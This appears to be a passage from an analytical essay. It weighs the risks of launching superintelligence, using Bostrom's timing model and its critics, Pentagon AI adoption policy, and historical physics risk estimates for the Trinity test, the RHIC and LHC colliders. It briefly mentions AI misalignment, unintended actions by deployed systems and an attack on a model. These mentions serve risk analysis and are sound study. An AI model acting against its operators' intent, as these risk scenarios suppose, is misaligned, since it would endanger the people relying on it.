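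On either reading, no public estimate supports the comparison. The memorandum does not estimate how likely slower adoption is to lose a war, how likely a misaligned system is to cause serious harm, or how large either loss would be. Classified annexes exist and could contain such estimates, but "must accept" is worded as an instruction rather than a finding. The metrics Hegseth orders would not supply the missing estimates either, because they cover speed of deployment, usage, effects on missions and the "objectivity" of models' answers, but not how often a system does something its operators didn't intend.

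Hegseth's reasoning is strongest where delay would clearly do harm. If an enemy's drones can already coordinate attacks and America's can't, soldiers may die while officials perfect a system that is already good enough. Most military software also can't cause a catastrophe, and treating invoice-sorting software as a weapon would waste time. But he weighs the risks of delay against those of an imperfect system only once, for everything from office software to attacks. A 30-day target also leaves little time for evaluation. METR's review of Anthropic's July models, for example, appeared nearly four months later.

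Misalignment differs from the danger in nuclear deterrence because it brings no military benefit. An unpredictable weapon may frighten an enemy a little, but it also endangers the army that uses it. Alignment work therefore serves the Pentagon's own aims, and its only drawback is the time it takes. Hegseth would need to know how much risk each month of testing removes and how much military advantage the delay gives up. The Hugging Face attack suggests that the risk removed by each month of testing isn't negligible for the newest models.

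### Possible falsifiers

The claim that nuclear weapons prevent attacks is hard to disprove. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, and Ukrainian troops held part of Russia's Kursk region for months from August 2024. Ministries can reply that they only promised to deter the most extreme attacks. Testing that claim would require them to say in advance which attacks count as extreme, which conflicts with their deliberate ambiguity about when they would retaliate. Still, a full-scale invasion of a nuclear state's heartland by another state would disprove the claim on any reasonable reading. The claim would also be weaker if Soviet records showed that Moscow never seriously considered attacking Western Europe, even in plans that left nuclear weapons aside, because deterrence would then have prevented much less than its defenders believe.

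Colby's claim that limited options could keep a war from escalating is easier to test, because officials can simulate the decisions in war games. According to the political scientist Paul Bracken, limited nuclear strikes in a large American game in 1983 led to an all-out war that killed half a billion people. If experienced players who didn't know the purpose of the exercise repeatedly reached that result with today's weapons, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Repeated games that ended after one or two small strikes would be weaker evidence for it, since players know that nobody will really die.

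The most useful evidence for judging whether the risk of nuclear war is acceptably low would be a full count of false alarms, including how many checks failed each time. If a government published this count, outsiders could use it to replace some of the guesses in Hellman's and Barrett's calculations. If a single person's judgment had repeatedly been the last barrier to a launch, a yearly risk as low as 0.02% would be very hard to believe.

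The Pentagon could test its claim about speed without a war by giving some units new models within 30 days and others the same models after six months of testing. It could then compare their results in exercises and count the unintended actions in each group. Hegseth's comparison would be false for that kind of system if the units that waited did about as well and had far fewer serious failures. He would be right to hurry if those units fell badly behind opponents who used the newest models and the testing had found little to fix.

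## When do expected benefits outweigh a chance of catastrophe?

Hegseth weighed the risks of delay against those of imperfect AI without putting a figure on either. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), puts figures on both for the much larger decision of whether and when to launch superintelligence. Bostrom has written about human extinction for more than two decades and still thinks AI could cause it. But he points out that everyone now alive will die anyway, mostly within a few decades, unless medicine improves enormously, which superintelligence might make possible. He therefore thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation than a person playing Russian roulette, the popular comparison for building AI.

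Bostrom counts only the interests of people who exist today, a form of the person-affecting view. He also takes the probability of catastrophe as given, and how to estimate it is a separate problem.

### The 97% limit

Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes the average person has about 40 years left. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in any year. If superintelligence could keep everyone permanently as healthy as that 20-year-old, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

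Suppose that launching it kills everyone with probability x and otherwise gives everyone those 1,400 years. The average remaining life is then (1 − x) × 1,400 years, compared with 40 if nobody launches it. Launching therefore gives people more years on average if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The limit is high because the assumed gain is large. If success extended remaining life to only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

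| Average remaining life after success | Highest risk of death at which launching adds years |
|---|---|
| 41 years | 2.4% |
| 45 years | 11% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 100 years | 60% |
| 1,400 years | 97% |

Bostrom also lets the quality of life vary. If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the 33% limit would rise to 67%.

Discounting, by contrast, lowers the limit. At a rate of 3%, Bostrom's middle setting, a year of life counts for about 3% less for each year that one has to wait for it. The average person's remaining life is then worth about 18 present years without superintelligence and about 33 with it, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom also considers people who value extra years less when they already have many, but this has a smaller effect. On his middle setting, doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable, and the limit falls from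 97% to about 93%.

Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows only that, under its assumptions, developing superintelligence would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%. When a reader in the online discussion took this to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, he replied that this would be highly misleading. He told another reader that he had picked the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. He thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view, but does not say that it is right. He also thinks philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies.

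He also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he summarizes its practical implications as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards *AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and then being ready to pause before deploying it fully. In one copy of the paper, he calls it "clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, and in another he calls it "plausible". "Plausible" is the better word, because the claim depends on a medical revolution that hasn't happened yet.

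### Now or later

Superintelligence could also be delayed to make it safer, just as a patient can put off an operation until surgeons get better at it. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of humanity. If superintelligence would have saved them all, 0.8% of people would lose their chance of a very long life during a year's delay. Everyone else would benefit from whatever reduction in risk the extra year of safety research achieved.

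Let V be the value of a successful launch to each person who lives to see it. Launching now at a 10% risk is worth 0.90 × V on average. Waiting a year is worth 0.992 × (1 − p) × V, where p is the risk by then. Waiting is better if 1 − p is more than 0.90/0.992, or 0.907, which means the risk must fall from 10% to below about 9.3%. This calculation leaves out the extra year of ordinary life that people get by waiting, which is worth very little next to 1,400 years but slightly favours delay.

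| Risk if launched now | Risk a year later must be below | Share of the risk the year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 80% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 15% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 7% |
| 25% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 0.8% |

The more dangerous the launch, the smaller the share of the risk that safety research must remove to justify a delay. In Amodei's range of 10 to 25%, a year's delay is justified if it removes a fourteenth of the risk at the low end or a fortieth at the high end. A delay of 90 days, the longest wait he proposes between stronger models, would only have to cut a 10% risk to about 9.8%. If the risk is below 0.8%, no amount of safety research could justify a full year's delay.

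Launching a year later brings every cure a year later, so the harm from delay is the same even if new medicines take years to test and manufacture and a launch would save no one at first. The harm would be smaller if AI could prevent only some deaths. If it could prevent half of them, a year's delay would only have to reduce a 10% risk of catastrophe to 9.6% to be justified.

Bostrom's own tables favour waiting less than this calculation does. Without discounting, he gets the following best delays:

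| The risk falls each year by | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of itself | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. Very fast research soon makes further delay unnecessary, while extremely slow research reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during a long delay.

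He gives no column for a 10% risk, but under his formula the best time to launch is once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is how fast the risk is falling (about 0.105 if it drops by a tenth each year). With his figures, that threshold is 18.6%, so someone facing a 10% risk should launch at once. By the simpler calculation, however, it is worth waiting a year to cut the risk from 10% to 9%.

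The two answers differ because Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, the constant yearly death rate at which people live 40 more years on average. That is about three times the share of humanity that actually dies each year, and it greatly overstates deaths during a short delay, because most people now alive will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8%, the formula justifies launching once the risk falls to 6.4%, so a 10% risk justifies waiting a little over four years. For much longer delays, 0.8% would be too low because the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

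### Swift to harbor

Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time before AGI exists from any pause between its creation and full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can test the real system and get its help. In his main example, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that, and 2% from then on. If AGI were available today with a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, and the risk at launch would still be about 10%.

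That pause ends exactly when the second stage does. Many of his other answers also fall at the end of a stage, so they depend largely on where he put the boundaries. In the model, it is also often best to reach AGI earlier than expected, because the fast stage then starts sooner. This is the reasoning behind "swift to harbor", and it depends on research being much more productive with a finished system than with the weaker models before it.

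The advice is also hard for a company to follow. The company would have to pause when its system had become most valuable, and for longer than its lead is likely to last. Bostrom accepts that leads are short, but he worries that longer pauses imposed by governments might drive the work to less careful countries or become permanent. If nobody can arrange the pause, his model gives much less reason to hurry through the stage before it.

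### Jones on growth and extinction

AI might also make people much richer. The economist Charles Jones has studied how much risk that could justify, and Bostrom summarises his work in a footnote. In "Life and Growth" (2016), Jones argues that as a society gets richer, extra consumption quickly loses value while extra years of life do not, so it can be best to restrain growth or redirect research towards saving lives. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), he imagines a planner who wants to maximise total well-being and can run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value.

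A simpler case with invented figures shows why. Suppose a single launch either kills everyone or multiplies everyone's consumption, and people value a year of life at six times their current annual consumption. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Value of an extra pound to someone who has become ten times richer | Consumption rises tenfold | Consumption rises a hundredfold | Consumption rises without limit |
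|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of its value now | 28% | 43% | Approaches 100% |
| A hundredth | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| A thousandth | 8% | 8% | 8% |

In the first row, every tenfold rise in consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so enough growth could justify almost any risk. In the second, unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better, so no amount of growth could justify a risk above 14%. In that case, people who already live comfortably would lose much more by dying than they could gain from more money.

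Bostrom reports that in Jones's model the planner can tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers death rates. In the simple case, the 13% limit rises to about 57% if people live twice as long as well as becoming ten times richer. The argument for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on medical progress, and an AI company that expects to make the world more productive but not much healthier has a far weaker case.

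### If future generations count

The results change a great deal on an *impersonal* view, which also counts future generations. Bostrom took that view in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which is about what humanity loses by developing technology late. He showed that even a very long delay could in theory be best if it made extinction less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose one of those years, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save ten million of them on average.

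Delay still carries a risk on this view, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk of extinction if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined, and tends to increase it otherwise. To adapt the 2026 paper's formula, one can replace the yearly death rate with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and assume that a successful launch would end that danger. The last row below sets this chance at 0.1%, and every row assumes that the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year.

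| What counts | Yearly cost of delay | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 18.6% | None |
| People alive today, with the actual death rate | 0.8% | 6.4% | 4 years |
| The survival of humanity | 0.1% | 0.9% | 22 years |

Many people care about both their own lives and future generations. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran Bostrom's model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to help future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, their best wait is 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is about 6% instead of 19%. A tenth of their life expectancy is 112 years, nearly three times what the average person has left today, but they would still expect to live for another thousand years.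 The case for hurrying is therefore fragile unless one gives future generations almost no weight.

### Häggström's criticism

Because Bostrom's earlier work had persuaded many people to take future generations seriously, some of his admirers were shocked that he now left them out. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, says the paper's statement of its limits works as "a kind of deniability clause". If anyone calls the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one view implies. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for what he publishes now and what he leaves for later, especially if superintelligence might arrive before he publishes the rest.

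Häggström had concerns about Bostrom's old position too, so he is not simply asking him to return to it. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking this literally. He now expresses the same worry, more strongly, about the new paper.

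Readers made similar complaints in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning every earlier generation should have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also said that existing people care about humanity's future. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. He said they spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the living, and leave their debts to the next generation. He added that his earlier papers were even further from how governments decide, and that he still thought they were worth writing.

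Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed and forget its limits. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said he was not particularly good at staying on message.

Bostrom is right that one can learn something by examining one moral view at a time. But Häggström has a good case against his unqualified claim that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence. Surgery risks only the patient's life, while superintelligence also puts future generations at risk, so the analogy is appropriate only if one has already decided to leave them out.

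### Are the benefits too speculative?

Nobody has yet reversed human ageing, but a defender of the benefit argument can reply that success needn't be likely. Suppose that superintelligence, if it doesn't kill us, has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 more years of life and otherwise leaves them with the 40 they would have had anyway. Survivors would then average 176 more years, and launching would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe was below 77%. If the chance of success were only 1%, that limit would be 25%.

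This reply could be used to justify almost any risk by imagining a long enough life. Discounting future years prevents this. At 3% a year, even an endless life counts as only about 33 undiscounted years, and a 10% chance of living for 1,400 years justifies a risk of about 7% instead of 77%. But many philosophers think it is irrational to care less about one's own well-being just because it is further in the future, so a critic can't simply choose a discount rate that gives the answer they want.

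Such cures might also come from sources other than superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that better medicine from another source would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would harm them no more than a delay of under ten years does now. A reader complained that he models the progress of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The complaint is fair, because AI well short of superintelligence might help to produce one. In reply to a related question, Bostrom said that longevity research has been slow so far but that AI might speed it up, which gives another reason to pause as late as possible.

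### One catastrophe or many separate deaths

A 10% chance of killing everyone means about 820 million expected deaths, as many as now occur in 13 years. In Bostrom's model, that gamble is equivalent to the certain death of a randomly chosen tenth of humanity. One of his readers concluded that the simplest version of the model would also justify killing almost 97% of people to give the rest 1,400-year lives. The reader thought this was horrible, but still better than a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants.

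In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that killing people might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the expected numbers are the same. Some people also object to outcomes as unequal as those of the lottery. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that life-years alone can't settle the question. Neither addresses the reader's point about survivors. When people die one by one, their families, languages and unfinished work usually outlast them. Many people care about this while they are alive, so even someone who counts only existing people has a reason to consider extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths.

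### Who gains and who loses

An average can hide large differences between people. An American man in his mid-eighties has about a 10% chance of dying within a year. If superintelligence could save him, a year's delay would be in his interest only if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to zero. For a healthy 20-year-old, a cut from 10% to 9.94% would be enough. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many moral theories do, makes the best launch date earlier.

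One could reply that the young should come first because old people have already had a full life. Bostrom doubts that life stops being valuable at about 70. He thinks it seems that way because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. His argument is persuasive on this point, but a young person who dies in a failed launch still loses far more ordinary life than an old one.

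The treatment might also reach only some people. If only 3,000 billionaires received it, the average remaining life would rise by about 0.0005 years, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 1 in 80,000. If a tenth of humanity received it, the average would be 176 years and the limit 77%, but nine people in ten would bear that risk without receiving the treatment. Bostrom mentions that the citizens of the leading country, or the people who launch the AI, might gain more than others, but he treats this as outside his subject. An institution that makes the benefit argument can't leave out who benefits, since it asks everyone to share the risk.

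### What life-years leave out

People want other things besides long and pleasant lives. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Kulveit mentioned wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He thought AI could help people understand the world, which most of them already find baffling. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the separate analysis of extinction risk that he had put off. This omission is important because many people now alive have that wish.

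Failure could also be worse than death. One reader worried that a few powerful people might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch made life as bad as a successful launch would make it good, for the same length of time, the 97% limit would fall to about 49%.

Häggström doubts that Bostrom's model describes what people want. He suspects that an average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and would not answer even 1%, let alone 20% or 95%. He considers it paternalistic to risk people's lives on the grounds that they haven't thought about the question properly. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

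Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. To reflect this reluctance, he gives each extra year of life less value than the one before. This rules out the coin flip but still allows very large risks when the possible gain is 1,400 years. People might become willing to take such risks if they believed the gain was possible, but nobody has shown that they would.

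### Evidence that could change the answer

Amodei's prediction that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years provides a fairly clear way to test the expected benefits. If medical researchers had used very powerful AI for ten years, and deaths from cancer, heart disease and dementia had fallen no faster than before, the benefit argument would be much weaker. A treatment that greatly slowed ageing, developed without superintelligence, would also weaken the case for hurrying, because people would lose much less by waiting.

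If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the claim that delay adds little safety is false when a year of research removes more than about 7% of that risk. Nobody can observe the risk directly, but evaluators can count failures that might lead to catastrophe, such as the Hugging Face attack. If the rate of such failures in equally capable models halved every year, and the risk fell with it, waiting until the risk was about 3% would be justified even at Bostrom's high death rate. If the rate hardly changed over several years of slower development, people who want a delay would need to explain what it was achieving.

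Bostrom argues for being "swift to harbor", or reaching AGI quickly, because he expects safety researchers to make much faster progress once they have the real system. Developers can test this expectation each time they build a more capable model. If model after model failed to help them find and fix serious problems any faster than its predecessor had, there would be little reason to rush towards AGI for the sake of safety.

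Researchers could also explain the gamble to large groups of people in several countries, ask them to assume that the 1,400 years are real, and find out what risk they would accept for themselves and what risk for everyone. If most accepted 10% or more for everyone, Häggström would be wrong about their preferences. If most refused even 1%, Bostrom's model would be a poor guide to the preferences of the people it counts.

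## How far can the risk estimates be trusted?

Bostrom's tables show how long to wait if the risk of launching superintelligence starts at 5% or 20%, but an institution has to find the starting figure itself. Because such a catastrophe has never happened, there are no past cases to count, so people have calculated such risks from physical theory, built them up from records of smaller accidents, or asked experts to guess.

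### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei, but light nuclei can also release energy by fusing at very high temperatures. During the war, Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If the reaction heated the surrounding air enough to sustain itself, it would spread around the world. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Oppenheimer had considered this "terrible possibility" by 1942. He took a train to Michigan to discuss it privately with Arthur Compton, another leader of the bomb project. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

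Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument against ignition in a report of August 1946. For the reaction to spread, newly heated air must gain energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists assumed a very high rate. Wherever else they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but only by a factor of about 1.6 at the worst one. A bomb would have had to fission more than a million kilograms of material to heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, whereas the Nagasaki bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

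*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946) concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nuclear reaction to spread through the atmosphere, but added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) treats this sentence as evidence that the people in charge went ahead with the first nuclear test without knowing that it was safe. But that test took place in July 1945, thirteen months before the report, so the report is only indirect evidence of what they knew. Later work supports the report's conclusion. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take both a bomb of 20 million megatons and seawater with twenty times its actual concentration of heavy hydrogen.

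The novelist Pearl Buck made the story famous in a 1959 magazine article. She wrote that Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

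The figure is probably worthless. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) points out that the 1946 report contains nothing from which anyone could derive a probability. When Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Many of Compton's remarks in the article also match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so Nautilus questions how much of the interview really took place. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck, although she had portrayed him as gambling with all of humanity. Later writers have also garbled the number. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure.

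Bethe said that ignition of the atmosphere "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and he was right. But in 1954 designers at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Since experts in Bethe's field could make such a mistake, their confidence alone does not show how far a safety calculation can be trusted.

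### The Moon, exploding stars and the Brookhaven collider

Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, smashes gold nuclei together. The main fear in 1999 was that it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had consumed the Earth. Brookhaven commissioned *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, in which Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explained that such a disaster would require several unlikely things to be true at once. For example, they knew of no plausible reason why a strangelet's most stable form would have a negative charge.

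They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei that have been striking the Moon for about five billion years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, saw a gap in this argument. A strangelet made on the Moon would be moving at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up before it came to rest. A collider's two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost motionless. The three physicists therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Any slow strangelets produced this way would drift into the gas that forms new stars and later cause those stars to explode. Since astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, such strangelets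 must be extremely rare. Dar and colleagues calculated that RHIC had less than two chances in a billion of making one in a year, and concluded that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years.

Kent pointed out that this does not follow. Two chances in a billion each year add up to about one expected strangelet over 500 million years, so the calculation allows a high probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth within that time.

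The first version of the Brookhaven review made a similar mistake when it described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent guesses that the reviewers had considered only what would follow if disaster were nearly certain. In that case, on their most cautious assumptions, about 10,000 dangerous strangelets should have formed on the Moon, and it could hardly have survived. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping. Its survival is therefore almost no evidence against a risk of that size.

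The table gives the published limits for ten years of running RHIC, after Jaffe and colleagues refined their calculations. The last column multiplies each limit by the six billion people then alive.

| Evidence and assumptions | Chance of disaster is below | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, middle case | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
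| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Exploding stars, Earth destroyed quickly | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Exploding stars, Earth destroyed over a billion years | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

Kent asks whether the government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and thinks it clearly would not have. He also compares the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which reject any yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. To be equally strict about killing everyone, a government would have to reject any yearly risk above about one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵), even without counting future generations. De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. But people buy insurance because they are normally willing to pay extra to avoid a small chance of a very large loss,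 and it is hard to see why they should treat a small chance of losing everyone more lightly.

These figures are upper limits, however, and if current theory is correct, the real risk is zero. After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring remarks from their paper and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. They now relied mainly on theory, which they thought was strong enough by itself. This is a defensible scientific position, but the American government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the paper's original version. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not ask the government to reconsider.

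The limits also depend on which natural collisions resemble those in the machine. Kent, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), observes that if only collisions between gold-like nuclei at RHIC's energies count, the Moon provides no limit. Jaffe and colleagues considered such assumptions contrived, and added that these assumptions would not make a dangerous strangelet more likely.

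### A correction that needed correcting

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005), published five years after RHIC began operating, raises a different objection to arguments from survival. People can only live on a planet that has not been destroyed, so they would see a long history of survival even if planets were often destroyed. The Earth's survival is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

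Tegmark and Bostrom tried to replace the flawed argument with a better one. If catastrophes were frequent, they reasoned, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They inferred that natural events sterilise a habitable planet less than once in a billion years. They combined this limit with Brookhaven's comparison of natural and artificial collisions and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

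Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* argued that their paper, which had corrected an error in an expert review, contained a fundamental error of its own. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first four billion years as one that formed early, so the date of the Earth's formation is not evidence about the rate. Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning would work only if a catastrophe could also prevent a planet from forming later in the same place. The collapse of empty space into a different state might do that, but an asteroid would not, and in most cases neither would a strangelet. Kent added that the comparison with natural collisions was a hundred times weaker on cautious assumptions.

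### Black holes and dense stars

When CERN built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), people worried mostly about microscopic black holes. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) gave a series of arguments, each meant to apply if the one before it failed. Theory predicts that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun long ago, and neither has been destroyed.

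Their third argument assumes that the black holes are stable and have lost their charge. It depends on the distance below which gravity would behave as if space had extra dimensions. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the black hole did serious harm to the Earth. If the distance is greater, a black hole could grow faster, but cosmic rays would also have made black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of dead stars. Those black holes would have stopped inside the stars and consumed them, yet astronomers observe such stars that are more than a billion years old. Their survival rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, which includes every distance at which a black hole could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth.

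Giddings and Mangano published no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, and objects that such a number means little because the chance that it is wrong is so much larger. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) used Giddings and Mangano's method to rule out stable charged black holes at a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

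### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this objection into a formula. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. The probability that matters also includes the cases in which the argument is flawed:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

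Suppose physicists calculate a one in a billion risk of catastrophe, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The total risk is the sum of 0.999 × one in a billion, or about one in a billion, if the argument is sound, and 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, if it is flawed. That comes to about one in ten million, roughly a hundred times the physicists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

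The table shows how the one-in-a-billion calculation changes with other assumptions.

| Chance of a flaw | A flaw implies a 1 in a million risk | A flaw implies a 1 in 10,000 risk | A flaw implies a 1 in 100 risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 999 million | 1 in 910 million | 1 in 91 million |

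A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on getting them right. The argument about exploding stars has around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument.

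The chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. Even if the chance of a flaw was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. This seems too harsh on the LHC, because a mistake in a safety argument doesn't create a danger. Several strange things about nature would also have to be true for the Earth to be destroyed. But Ord and colleagues are right that someone should have to argue for the figure.

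Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but they say that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. A collider is different because physicists can describe, at least roughly, how it might cause a disaster.

The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In the worked example, this would reduce the total risk from one in ten million to about 1.1 in a billion. But if one in ten of the flaws in the first argument also invalidated the second, the risk would be about 11 in a billion. Arguments about colliders often share assumptions, because even the evidence from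 the Moon and stars requires some theory about how strangelets behave.

### Two estimates for altered flu viruses

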